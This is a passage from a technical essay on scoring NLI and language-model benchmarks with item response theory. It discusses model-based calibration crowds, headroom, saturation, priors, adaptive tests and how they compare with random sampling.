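Collecting a thousand human answers for each of SNLI's 10,000 test pairs would take about 56,000 hours of work at the pace of the 2016 crowd. Language models can label the whole set in a tiny fraction of that time. Researchers who use models as the calibration crowd can therefore estimate a curve for every item in a test set and put dozens of test sets on one scale. Lalor and colleagues used such artificial crowds as early as 2019.

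With a crowd of models, θ measures a system's ability relative to the models chosen for the crowd, not relative to people. The item difficulties depend on the same choice. Suppose the crowd has a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and two systems are at 1 and 2. If a researcher adds an equal number of weak models with a mean of −3 and the same spread, the combined crowd has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8. After rescaling, the two systems are at 1.39 and 1.94, and a sentence pair with a difficulty of 0 is at 0.83. The gap between the systems has shrunk by almost half, although neither system has changed.

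A scale calibrated on human answers also depends on who answers, but a human crowd roughly represents an existing population, such as American crowd workers. No comparable population of models exists, and next year's models will differ from this year's. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites this dependence as a difference between IRT and its own approach, which doesn't need a crowd to define difficulty.

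### Headroom in 29 test sets

In the first large comparison of this kind, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021), Vania, Htut and colleagues examined which of 29 English test sets could still distinguish between strong models. They trained 18 transformer language models on each task and saved each one after 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% of the maximum training, and at its best performance. This gave 90 answers per item, and they fitted a single 3PL model to the answers from all the test sets.

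Their main measure, locally estimated headroom, is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model, which was usually one called ALBERT-XXL-v2. In the 3PL model the slope is

headroom = a(1 − c) × L(1 − L)

where L is the 2PL probability at that ability. If the slope is steep, a slightly better model should have a noticeably better chance of getting the item right. For an item with a = 2 and no guessing, headroom is 0.50 when the item's difficulty equals the best model's ability, and only 0.01 when the difficulty is 2.5 units lower.

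Headroom is also 0.01 when the difficulty is 2.5 units higher. A low value can therefore mean that an item is far too easy or far too hard, and only the hard items may become useful as models improve. SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI) had little headroom because their items were too easy. Along with a small set called CommitmentBank, they had the lowest difficulties of the classification tasks. RoBERTa-Large, one of the strongest models, got 92.7% on SNLI and 89.7% on MNLI, where people get about 92%.

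Adversarial NLI (ANLI) had many hard items, and RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on it was only 50.8%. Its annotators had written hypotheses to fool strong models, over three rounds. HellaSwag and Quoref, a reading test in which the answer is a stretch of text, were among the sets with the most headroom, none of which were NLI sets.

SNLI and MNLI contained many items with high discrimination, but most were easy. They separated barely trained models from well-trained ones but did little to separate good models from each other. Difficulty for the models also differed from difficulty for people. Entailment was the easiest label in the human results of 2016, but the 20 MNLI pairs that were easiest for the models were all neutral. The hardest was an entailment pair that most people would probably find trivial, in which a speaker recalls that children were "pushed out of adult conversation" and the hypothesis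 repeats this almost word for word.

Vania and colleagues deliberately included weak models, because using only strong models can give a poor fit. As with people, the answers of strong models would show only the flat top of an easy pair's curve. Twelve of the 18 models were small versions of RoBERTa trained on between a million and a billion words, and the unfinished checkpoints added still weaker respondents.

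Five checkpoints of one model are hardly five independent respondents. Much of the evidence for each curve also comes from weak models, while headroom depends on the curve's upper end. Vania and colleagues tested how much this matters by refitting without their four strongest models. Across the 29 test sets, the new headroom values correlated with the old ones at 0.955, so the comparison between sets seems fairly robust, even if the estimates for single items contain errors.

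### NLI sets and newer models

Three years later, the same sets looked more useful. Madaan and colleagues tested three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and three Mistral models on SNLI, MNLI, ANLI, HANS and αNLI. HANS contains pairs on which simple rules, such as counting shared words, fail. αNLI has a different format, in which the model picks the likelier of two explanations for a pair of events.

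Accuracy was poor on most sets when the prompt contained no worked examples. It rose sharply with one example and levelled off at around ten. At that point, larger models were clearly ahead of smaller ones on every set except αNLI, where the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about 85% and the largest did little better. No model exceeded 70% on ANLI. *MERGE* (2025), another NLI study, reproduced the smallest Llama's score on SNLI with two different sets of worked examples, so that score doesn't seem to depend on which examples are used.

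Whether a test set is saturated depends on which models are tested and how, so these results are consistent with the finding that SNLI and MNLI were saturated in 2021. The earlier models had been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs from the same corpora, whereas the Llama and Mistral models were given a handful of examples in a prompt. The Llama models also differ fiftyfold in size.

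Madaan and colleagues also trained an 8- and a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch to see whether the sets could track progress during training. They measured how steadily accuracy rose from one checkpoint to the next using a rank correlation that equals 1 if accuracy never falls. On SNLI the correlation was 0.64 for the larger model but 0.05 for the smaller one. The smaller model's accuracy stayed at chance on SNLI, MNLI and HANS throughout, because the pairs were too hard for it, so the sets could not track its progress.

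The most recent scores come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight language models in November 2026 without giving them worked examples. RTE, a small set from the early entailment competitions, has only two labels. The ANLI column averages the three rounds.

| Model | MNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 91.3% | 75.2% |
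| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 87.0% | 51.4% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 80.1% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 85.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 88.5% | 57.7% |
| Grok 4.7 (first 400 items per task) | 71.8% | 88.8% | 77.9% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 80.9% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa, trained on NLI | 87.8% | 70.8% | 56.1% |

ANLI separates these models best. The top three on MNLI are within half a point of each other on that set but span 24 points on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which were trained on the same data but differ in size, are 0.5 points apart on MNLI (about one standard error of the difference) and 10 points apart on ANLI (roughly eight standard errors).

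MNLI still produces large gaps further down the table, but they are hard to interpret as gaps in ability. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, does best on ANLI and second worst on MNLI, far behind a RoBERTa model from 2019. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute Muse Glimmer's low score to its overuse of one label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of the MNLI pairs, although each label is correct for only about a third. MNLI therefore seems to measure partly whether a model distinguishes between the labels in the same way as the annotators.

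Results on new sentence pairs support this reading. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected 368 pairs based on Wikipedia text from September 2026 or later, and kept only those to which volunteers gave the intended label. Grok 4.7 labeled 98.2% of the new MNLI-style pairs correctly, and all eight models scored between 93% and 100% on the pairs written for the experiment. The models could clearly do the task once disputed labels were removed, but the new pairs were too easy to show which models were better.

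Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a way to put a number on saturation. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models can't be reliably told apart and are close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are merely tied, well below that ceiling, they call it stagnation, because better models may still pull ahead. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with its standard error:

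R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, saturation = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and approaches 0 as they move further apart. The standard error uses the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself, so that very large test sets don't automatically look unsaturated. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high.

The index is 0.77 for RTE, 0.19 for MNLI and 0.02 for ANLI across the language models in the table, excluding Grok, which has smaller samples. Of the three, only RTE is saturated, partly because it has just 277 pairs. MNLI's low value shows a weakness of the index, which doesn't distinguish gaps caused by labelling habits from other gaps. The table also has no models from Anthropic or Google, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so ANLI may have less room for improvement than these scores suggest.

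### Thousands of items and few respondents

The 2016 study had nearly a thousand respondents for 90 items. Datasets of model answers usually have far more items than respondents, with perhaps a hundred models and ten thousand items. The total number of answers is larger, but each item's curve is still estimated from only about a hundred of them, fewer than the 250 that Livingston gives as a minimum for the 2PL model.

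Adding items doesn't make the item parameters more certain. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) found in simulations that the error in the item parameters is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of respondents, and the error in ability to the square root of the number of items. Ten times as many sentence pairs would cut the error in a system's ability to about a third but leave each pair's curve as uncertain as before. Asking the same model again reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add a respondent.

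With a small crowd, the data also can't determine the parameters of some items. The log odds of success are aθ + β, where β = −ab measures how easy the item is. If every model gets a pair right, a larger β always makes those answers more probable, and any value of a fits them if β is large enough. For a crowd with abilities between −2 and 2, a curve with a = 1 and b = −10 and one with a = 3 and b = −5 both predict at least a 99.9% chance of success for every model.

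Such items made up 4% of the data in Vania and colleagues' study, counting those that every model got wrong. Leaving them out hardly changed the comparison between test sets.

If every model above some ability answers an item correctly and every model below it fails, the estimate of the item's discrimination, a, grows without limit, because a steeper curve always fits better. This is unlikely with a thousand respondents but quite possible with twenty.

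Difficulty is also hard to estimate for items on which strong and weak models do equally well. Difficulty is b = −β/a, so when the slope a is close to zero, a tiny change in it changes b a lot. For example, if about 60% of models get a sentence pair right at every level of ability, β is about 0.4. The pair's difficulty is then −8 if a = 0.05 and −40 if a = 0.01. The two curves differ by less than two percentage points between θ = −2 and θ = 2, so the responses of a realistic crowd of models could not distinguish them.

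Takayama and Shimizu calibrated all 14,042 questions of MMLU, with a separate ability for each of its 57 subjects. For 3,697 of the questions, about a quarter, the estimated discrimination was exactly zero and the difficulty undefined. Their method doesn't allow negative discrimination, so a question that models with higher ability are less likely to answer correctly also ends up at zero. Anyone using discrimination to look for wrong labels would have to allow negative values.

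*An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) reports fitting mirt, the package Lalor and colleagues used in 2016, to the answers of 2,211 models on six benchmarks. It worked for the two benchmarks with fewer than 800 items but failed to converge for the four with more than 1,100. Qu and colleagues attribute the failures to ill-conditioned data, such as items with nearly constant answers. A variational package, py-irt, ran but was much less accurate than the other methods in simulations, so speed alone is not a good reason to rely on variational estimates.

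Their own algorithm estimates abilities and item parameters together. At each step it replaces the likelihood with a simpler quadratic function, then updates discrimination, easiness and ability in turn. It was at least 41 times faster than the alternatives. Joint estimation is unreliable on short tests, but this is much less of a problem with thousands of items than with 90.

### How priors help

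A prior on the item parameters prevents estimates from running off to infinity. Take a pair that 50 models of average ability all get right, and give β a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate now maximizes

50 × log(1 / (1 + exp(−β))) − β²/8

A larger β always improves the first term, but by less and less, while the penalty keeps growing. The gain and the penalty balance at β = 3.9, a 98% chance of success, which is a sensible summary of 50 right answers out of 50. With 200 right answers out of 200, the estimate would be 5.1, or 99.4%.

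Vania and colleagues first used the very wide item priors of Lalor and colleagues (2019), but some runs failed, so they switched to priors with a standard deviation of 1. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also uses normal priors to stabilize estimates when items far outnumber respondents.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of priors directly. They used the answers of up to 192 models to two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, counting refusals as correct. They split the models into two random halves, fitted a 2PL model to each half, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first. Without priors, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination in the second half on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. A large drop was to be expected,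 because the highest of many noisy estimates are mostly ones that are too high by chance. With priors on discrimination and easiness, the items kept 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

That is a big improvement, which matters for building a short test from the most discriminating items. But a prior can't add information that is missing from the models' answers. If every model gets a pair right, the estimate of a is the typical value that the prior assumes, and the estimate of its difficulty is little more than a guess.

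### Using answer probabilities

Another way to get more information from a small set of models is to record more than whether each answer is right. A language model assigns a probability to each possible label before it chooses one. If it gives the gold label a probability of 0.55 on one sentence pair and 0.99 on another, both answers count as right and the difference is lost.

Takayama and Shimizu keep this information by using the probability of the correct answer, q, as a fractional response. In the log-likelihood of an answer, q simply replaces the 0 or 1:

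q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The slope with respect to ability is then a(q − p), the same as a(x − p) for ordinary answers. Models that return only their chosen answer can therefore share a scale with models that return probabilities. The method assumes that q has mean p, the chance of success given by the item's curve. If so, the variance of q is at most p − p² = p(1 − p), the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, because q lies between 0 and 1 and q² is therefore never larger than q.

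In a simulation with 100 items and 100 respondents who gave ordinary answers, adding 50 respondents who gave probabilities reduced the errors in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 who gave ordinary answers. But when Takayama and Shimizu started from 100 respondents who gave probabilities and added some who gave ordinary answers, the item estimates at first got worse, because the method gives the ordinary answers the same weight as the probabilities even though they are noisier. The size of these effects depends on how much the researchers assumed the probabilities would fluctuate.

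Real data fit the assumption about averages poorly. The MMLU calibration combined 6,544 models from two public leaderboards, one with probabilities and one with ordinary answers. The 22 models that appeared on both tended to get higher ability estimates from the ordinary answers. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 on every question has an average q of 0.6 but an accuracy of 100%. Converting the probabilities into choices mostly closed the gap in accuracy between the leaderboards. Some models also have no usable probability, because they write out their reasoning before they answer.

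For NLI, fractional scoring has the added problem that it rewards confidence in the gold label even where that confidence is a mistake. On the pair about the two dogs and the sleeping cat, a system that splits its probability evenly between neutral and contradiction, much as people do, would score 0.5, while a system certain of contradiction, the gold label, would score 1.

### Items that favour particular models

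In the 1PL and 2PL models, as long as discrimination is positive, a system with a higher θ has a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, drop this restriction. LSIRM stands for latent space item response model. It places every system and every item at a point on a map, and the log odds of success fall with the distance between them:

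log odds = θ + β − distance(system, item)

If two systems both have θ = 1, and an item with β = 0 is 0.5 units from the first and 2 units from the second, their chances of answering it correctly are 62% and 27%. Another item could be closer to the second system and reverse the order. The algorithm estimates the positions from the systems' answers, without using the content of the items.

Luo and colleagues fitted an item response model to the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Items from the same task often fell into separate groups by correct answer. In a task called Web of Lies, where the answer is yes or no, one model got all 122 "yes" items right and none of the 128 "no" items, and another did the reverse. Their accuracies were 49% and 51%, about what guessing would give.

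The researchers then tested whether the map captures more than such habits. They took 100 of the models, hid about a tenth of their answers and predicted them, first from each model's success rate for every combination of task and correct answer, and then with the map added. Adding the map raised the typical predicted probability of the actual outcomes from about 70% to 72%. This modest gain appeared in all ten repetitions.

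The habits can strongly affect rankings. In another version, Luo and colleagues gave each model a separate bonus or penalty for each correct answer, such as "yes" or "B". A small Phi-3 model and a much larger DeepSeek model answered 3,253 and 3,239 items correctly, but on 2,158 items only one of them was right. Leaving the bonuses and penalties out of the score moved the Phi-3 model from 396th to 814th and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th.

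Removing these habits doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. In a separate experiment with 17 models, Luo and colleagues compared rankings based on option letters with one based on the text of the options, where letters play no role. Removing the estimated letter habits lowered the correlation with the text-based ranking from 0.98 to 0.88. Which ranking is better depends on whether one counts a bias towards certain answers as part of performance.

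A model's bias toward one label should usually count against it in NLI, since a system that calls everything neutral performs badly in practice, but the bias should also be reported separately. Lalor and colleagues found that human answers divided into three abilities, one for each gold label. The lopsided answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Muse Glimmer on MNLI suggest that language models' answers to NLI pairs would divide in the same way.

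## What the method gains and loses against accuracy

IRT gives each system a position on a scale, θ, whether people or models supply the calibration answers. Accuracy, by contrast, estimates the share of a larger collection of pairs that the system would label correctly, provided the test pairs are a random sample from that collection.

### A success rate and a position on a scale

An invented collection of 10,000 sentence pairs shows the difference:

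| Kind of pair | Number | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,000 | 98% | 98% |
| Discriminating | 2,000 | 75% | 85% |
| Disputed | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| All pairs | 10,000 | 88.6% | 90.6% |

An IRT procedure would keep mainly the 2,000 discriminating pairs, because nearly every system gets the easy pairs right and ability makes no difference on the disputed ones. On those 2,000 pairs, B scores 85% and the other system 75%, a lead of ten points instead of two. Both scores are well below the systems' accuracies on the whole collection, so raw accuracy on a set selected with IRT doesn't estimate accuracy on the collection it came from.

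Accuracy on a subset chosen by item parameters can also overstate accuracy on the full benchmark. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) grouped texts by their estimated item parameters and kept those closest to the centre of each group. Several detectors were more accurate on this smaller set than on the full benchmark, although the pattern across detectors was similar. Accuracy on the 124 pairs from 2016 also doesn't estimate accuracy on SNLI, because the procedure removed every entailment pair on which an original annotator had disagreed.

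If the whole collection has been calibrated, the curves offer a way back to a success rate. One scores the system on n pairs, estimates θ, and uses the curves to predict its results on the rest:

estimated accuracy = (right answers on the n pairs + Σ p_i(θ) over the other N − n pairs) / N

Suppose a system gets 75 of 100 selected pairs right, and the curves predict an average success rate of 0.89 on the other 9,900. Its estimated accuracy on the full set is (75 + 8,811) / 10,000 = 88.9%. Nearly all of this estimate comes from the predictions, so its reliability depends on how accurate the curves are.

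### The sampling error of accuracy

The standard error of accuracy on a random sample of N pairs is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the true success rate. At 90%, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points for 124 pairs and 0.3 points for 10,000. Two standard errors either side give a range of about 85% to 95% for the short test and 89.4% to 90.6% for the long one. The formula assumes independent pairs, so the true error is somewhat larger for a test set like SNLI's, where several hypotheses share a caption.

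When two systems are tested on the same N pairs, the standard error of the gap in their accuracy depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on a share d of the pairs and the gap is g, the standard error is √((d − g²) / N). The top two systems on the Stanford list are 0.8 points apart, and exactly one of them is right on at most 14.6% of the pairs. The standard error of their gap is at most 0.4 points on 10,000 pairs, but could be as large as 3.4 points on 124.

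In the invented collection, selecting discriminating pairs makes the two systems easier to tell apart. Suppose exactly one system is right on 20% of the discriminating pairs, and both are right or both are wrong on every other pair. On 124 discriminating pairs, their ten-point gap has a standard error of 3.9 points, so it is 2.6 standard errors wide. On 124 random pairs, their two-point gap is only 1.1 standard errors wide, and separating the systems as clearly would take about 650 random pairs.

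Random samples also vary in difficulty. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, point out that models tend to fail on the same items, so an unusually hard sample lowers all their scores together. If M models have equally variable answers, and the correlation between any two models' results across items is ρ, the average score shifts by a typical amount of

SE × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

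When models are tested on the same sample of pairs, an easy or hard sample tends to shift their accuracies together, so averaging over more models doesn't remove the error. If each model's accuracy has a standard error of 2.7 points and the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.4, the standard error of the mean accuracy is 1.8 points for 20 models and still 1.7 points for 2,000. The shared shift has little effect on rankings within one sample, but it makes accuracies from two different samples hard to compare. The IRT ability estimate, θ, doesn't have this problem if both samples are on one calibrated scale, because it takes the difficulty of the pairs into account.

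### Rankings from small samples

Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether IRT ranks systems more consistently than accuracy does, using SQuAD 2.0, a question answering dataset rather than an NLI one. Of the 161 systems with answers to the 11,873 development questions, 115 also had scores on a separate test set. The researchers drew two non-overlapping samples of development questions, ranked the 115 systems on each, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They did this with accuracy and with abilities from an IRT model refitted to each sample.

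The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.95 means that the two rankings order 2.5% of the pairs differently. The IRT rankings agreed with each other more than the accuracy rankings did at every sample size, and the difference was largest for small samples. The same was true when the researchers compared rankings from development samples with rankings on the full test set.

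The advantage disappeared when they used all the development questions:

| Ranking on all development questions | τ with test accuracy | τ with test ability |
|---|---|---|
| By accuracy | 0.953 | 0.931 |
| By IRT ability | 0.944 | 0.950 |

Each measure predicts itself best, so accuracy is slightly better than IRT for predicting which systems will have the highest accuracy on new questions, at least on a test this large. Rodriguez and colleagues describe IRT's rankings as modestly more reliable, which seems fair only for small samples. Agreement between two IRT rankings also shows only that the method is consistent, which doesn't mean it measures the right thing. The IRT model also used the answers of all 115 systems to each small sample, which a developer who wants to score one new system may not have.

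A second experiment compared five ways to choose questions when each new answer is expensive to grade. A 2PL model was fitted to 80% of the systems, and questions for ranking the other 20% were then chosen at random, by highest difficulty, by highest discrimination, by the highest sum of the two, or by highest information at the systems' current ability estimates. In small samples, the last three methods gave similar results and beat random selection, while selection by difficulty did worse than random. With more questions, the results of all five methods converged.

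Selecting questions by difficulty failed because many of the hardest questions are ones that almost no system gets right, sometimes because the official answer is wrong, and such questions can't be used to rank systems. Selecting by information did no better than selecting by discrimination alone. Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that it works less well early on because the ability estimates are still unstable.

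### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test also selects items by information, but it updates the choice after each of the respondent's answers. Suppose all the available pairs have a discrimination of 2, and a system's estimate starts at the crowd's average, 0. The first pair has a difficulty of 0. A right answer raises the estimate, the posterior mode, to 0.52, so the next pair has about that difficulty. If the system gets that pair wrong, the estimate falls to 0.17, and the third pair has a difficulty close to 0.17. Each well-matched pair adds about 1 unit of information, so after ten pairs the standard error is about 1/√11 = 0.30.

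Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this procedure to language models during training. They fitted 2PL models to the answers of 102 existing models on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU but no NLI sets. They then scored 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models. They compared the adaptive test with accuracy on random items and with θ on random items to separate the effects of scoring and item selection.

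| | 10 items | 50 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank error on a related benchmark** | | | | |
| Accuracy, random items | 20.0 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 9.1 |
| θ, random items | 14.1 | 11.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| θ, adaptive items | 10.1 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| **Fluctuation between checkpoints** | | | | |
| Accuracy, random items | 29.0 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| θ, random items | 18.2 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
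| θ, adaptive items | 10.7 | 6.5 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Lower rank error and lower fluctuation are better. Rank error measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank by accuracy on another that tests a similar ability. Fluctuation is the total movement of the score from checkpoint to checkpoint, relative to its overall change during training.

Replacing accuracy with θ accounted for most of the improvement in rank error. The reduction in fluctuation came mostly from choosing items adaptively, since θ fluctuated slightly more than accuracy when both used 500 random items. θ estimated from 50 adaptively chosen items had a slightly lower rank error than accuracy on 500 random ones.

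Adaptive selection also mostly avoided mislabelled questions, which tend to have low discrimination. On average, a 100-item test from MMLU contained 0.75 known mislabelled questions with random selection and 0.01 with adaptive selection. Test length can also vary. In one example, Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing once the standard error was smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard, which took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

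An adaptive test needs suitable items at every ability level. Hofmann and colleagues note that if no model in the calibration crowd solved certain items, the IRT model assigns them all practically the same high difficulty. Those estimates can't be used to identify the hardest items for a stronger model. The 2016 scales would lack suitable items at even lower ability levels, since their hardest pair has a difficulty of 1.28.

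### Short tests against random samples

A random sample is the obvious baseline for any short test, and it is harder to beat than one might expect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 75% of their models to calibrate and select items for short safety tests, and the other 25% to measure how well those tests predicted full results. They applied the same prediction step to random sets of the same size, so any difference came from how the items were selected.

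About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. With 25 items, the advantage fell to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random items did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Three fixed 25-item tests, each for a different ability, also had less error than random sets, though for one ability the difference was small (0.065 compared with 0.067).

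In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran a larger comparison on 19 benchmarks, including two NLI sets, MNLI and RTE. They estimated models' full accuracy from at most 200 items, using the complete results of other models. In one condition, they split the models at random, using three quarters for calibration and the rest for testing. In the other, they calibrated on the weakest half and tested on the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

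| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| IRT prediction | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| IRT prediction combined with a weighted average | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Regression on random items | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random items with a correction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

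For new models similar to earlier ones, IRT was clearly better than plain accuracy. But with 50 items, a regression that learned to predict full accuracy from answers to random items did better still. For new models stronger than the earlier ones, both IRT methods were worse than plain accuracy, and the regression failed badly. Accuracy on random items was about equally good in both cases because it doesn't depend on earlier models.

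The last method in the table also uses earlier models. It predicts the new model's result on every item, then uses the tested items to correct the average prediction, so poor predictions add little error. It was the only method that still beat random sampling on average for stronger models, though its advantage had almost vanished at 200 items.

(Zhang and colleagues also state that random sampling with twice the data beats every other method even for similar models. Their own averages contradict this: accuracy on 100 random items has an error of 3.3 points, and the regression on 50 items has an error of 2.9.)

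Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, found that IRT isn't needed to choose items for similar models either. They selected questions whose answers were closely related to the total score but not to each other, then predicted the total with a regression that allows for combinations of answers. With results from 30 earlier models, this gave smaller errors and better rankings than tinyBenchmarks, a well-known IRT method. With only 15, tinyBenchmarks gave smaller errors but not better rankings. They advise against using their fixed subsets for models much stronger or weaker than the earlier ones, since such a model may pass or fail every question in the subset.

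The most recent comparison, by Ling and colleagues, covers 70 benchmarks. Averaged over several sample sizes, the error on 44 text benchmarks was 3.47 points for random samples and 3.65 for tinyBenchmarks. When the calibration models were older than the test models, the errors were 2.01 and 2.27. These results are weak evidence about IRT at its best, because the main experiments calibrated on only five models, far too few to estimate an item's curve. But a developer with a new benchmark and few earlier results would be in a similar situation.

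Ling and colleagues' own method is a small improvement on random sampling. They run five models on a random pool of items, draw 128 random subsets, and keep the subset on which the models' average scores are closest to their averages on the whole pool. This lowered the error on the text benchmarks to 2.92 points, mainly by avoiding unusually easy or hard samples.

Two other results also favour simple methods. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that choosing items by information didn't reliably beat random selection at reproducing a full ranking, although the ranking was easy to reproduce even with random subsets. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which studied an AI agent that its developers kept changing, found that selecting items from several difficulty levels worked best overall. Methods that clustered items, including one that used IRT parameters, did worse than random sampling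 once the subset reached 38.5% of the benchmark.

Sampling by difficulty estimates accuracy more precisely by using what is known about the items. In the invented collection, system A's accuracy on 124 random pairs has a standard error of 2.9 points. The same number of pairs can instead be drawn at random within groups, with 52 easy, 46 discriminating and 26 disputed. Weighting the groups' success rates by their shares of the collection (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) then reduces the standard error to 2.1 points, about the same as with 228 random pairs. The weighted result is still an unbiased estimate of accuracy on the whole collection, even if some pairs are in the wrong group.

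### Why the best-looking items disappoint

Choosing the items with the highest estimated discrimination tends to select items whose discrimination is overestimated. An estimate can be high because the item discriminates well or because of luck in the calibration answers, and the items at the top of the list tend to have had both. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that the highest of N noisy scores is too high on average, and by more when N is larger or the scores are less reliable.

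Suppose the true discriminations in a pool of sentence pairs are normally distributed with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, and a small calibration crowd adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.6. The reliability of the estimates is then

λ = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.31

The top 5% of pairs have an average estimated discrimination of 3.0, which is 1.5 above the mean. Only a share λ = 0.31 of that excess is real on average, so their true discrimination averages 1.5 + 0.31 × 1.5, or about 2.0. If a larger crowd reduced the error to 0.1, the reliability λ would be 0.94, and the top 5% would have an average estimate of 2.35 and an average true value of 2.30.

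In the first case, selection still finds better pairs than average, but the test will seem more precise than it is. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the test would appear to have about (3.0/2.0)² = 2.25 times its true information for systems near the pairs' difficulty. The actual standard error would be about 1.5 times the stated one. Enlarging the pool of candidate pairs without enlarging the crowd makes this worse, since more pairs could have their discrimination overestimated by chance.

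Detecting the problem requires new respondents, because luck in the original respondents' answers produced the high estimates and new respondents are unlikely to repeat it. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a split-half test without priors, the best items lost most of their apparent discrimination once the researchers refitted the item response model to answers from other language models. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of the same bias in randomized experiments, found that selecting on one part of the data and estimating on another brings the bias close to zero. Splitting the data this way leaves a smaller sample for each step.

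Having few respondents can also make the selection of items unstable. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026), with only 18 models available, used IRT to measure how similar items are and compared the results between different groups of models. On one benchmark, NexusBench, the similarities from different groups had a correlation of only 0.30. The 2016 study is much less exposed to these problems because it had nearly one thousand respondents per pair and removed only the flattest items instead of keeping only the steepest.

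### The costs of a calibrated scale

That kind of precision requires many more human answers than accuracy does, since accuracy needs only the gold labels. Lalor, Wu and Yu collected about 176,000 usable answers for 180 pairs, which took the crowd roughly 1,000 hours. With five votes per pair, the same number of answers would have been enough to check the gold labels of about 35,000 pairs.

Models cost less than human respondents, but calibration still takes many answers. Running 100 models on 10,000 pairs produces a million answers. A 100-pair test then saves 9,900 answers for each new system, so it takes about 100 new systems to save as many answers as calibration used. If a public leaderboard already has the calibration answers, as in the study by Hofmann and colleagues, the test saves answers overall from the first new system.

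The scale also needs maintenance. As systems improve, the existing pairs become too easy, and someone has to write harder ones, collect answers to them and link them to the old scale. If the scale was calibrated on answers from models, those models also become less similar to the systems under test, and Zhang and colleagues found that IRT lost its advantage under that condition. A fixed accuracy test also becomes too easy, but its scores remain comparable without new calibration.

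Leaked test pairs distort scores more on a short test. If 12 pairs leak into a system's training data, its accuracy can rise by nearly ten points on a test of 124 pairs but by only about 0.1 points on a test of 10,000. The effect on θ may be larger or smaller, depending on which pairs leak. Adaptive tests can draw on a large pool of items, but they use some far more than others. In Hofmann and colleagues' procedure, every test of a benchmark begins with the same item.

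*Humanity's First Exam* (2026) deals with leaks by keeping most of its questions private. Its developers fitted a 2PL model to the answers of 26 model configurations, grouped 136 original questions by difficulty and type, and chose the most discriminating fifth of each group. They published these 28 questions with three variants of each, and kept the other 432 questions and variants private. The public part ranks models almost exactly as the whole set does, with a correlation of 0.97. But the most discriminating questions are now the first to leak, so a random public sample might be wiser.

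Finally, θ is harder to explain than accuracy. Most readers understand what it means for a system to label 88% of pairs correctly. To understand a θ of 0.42, they need to know who the calibration crowd was, which items the scale contains and how large the standard error is. Converting θ to a percentile or a predicted accuracy makes it easier to read but adds assumptions.

### Choosing between them

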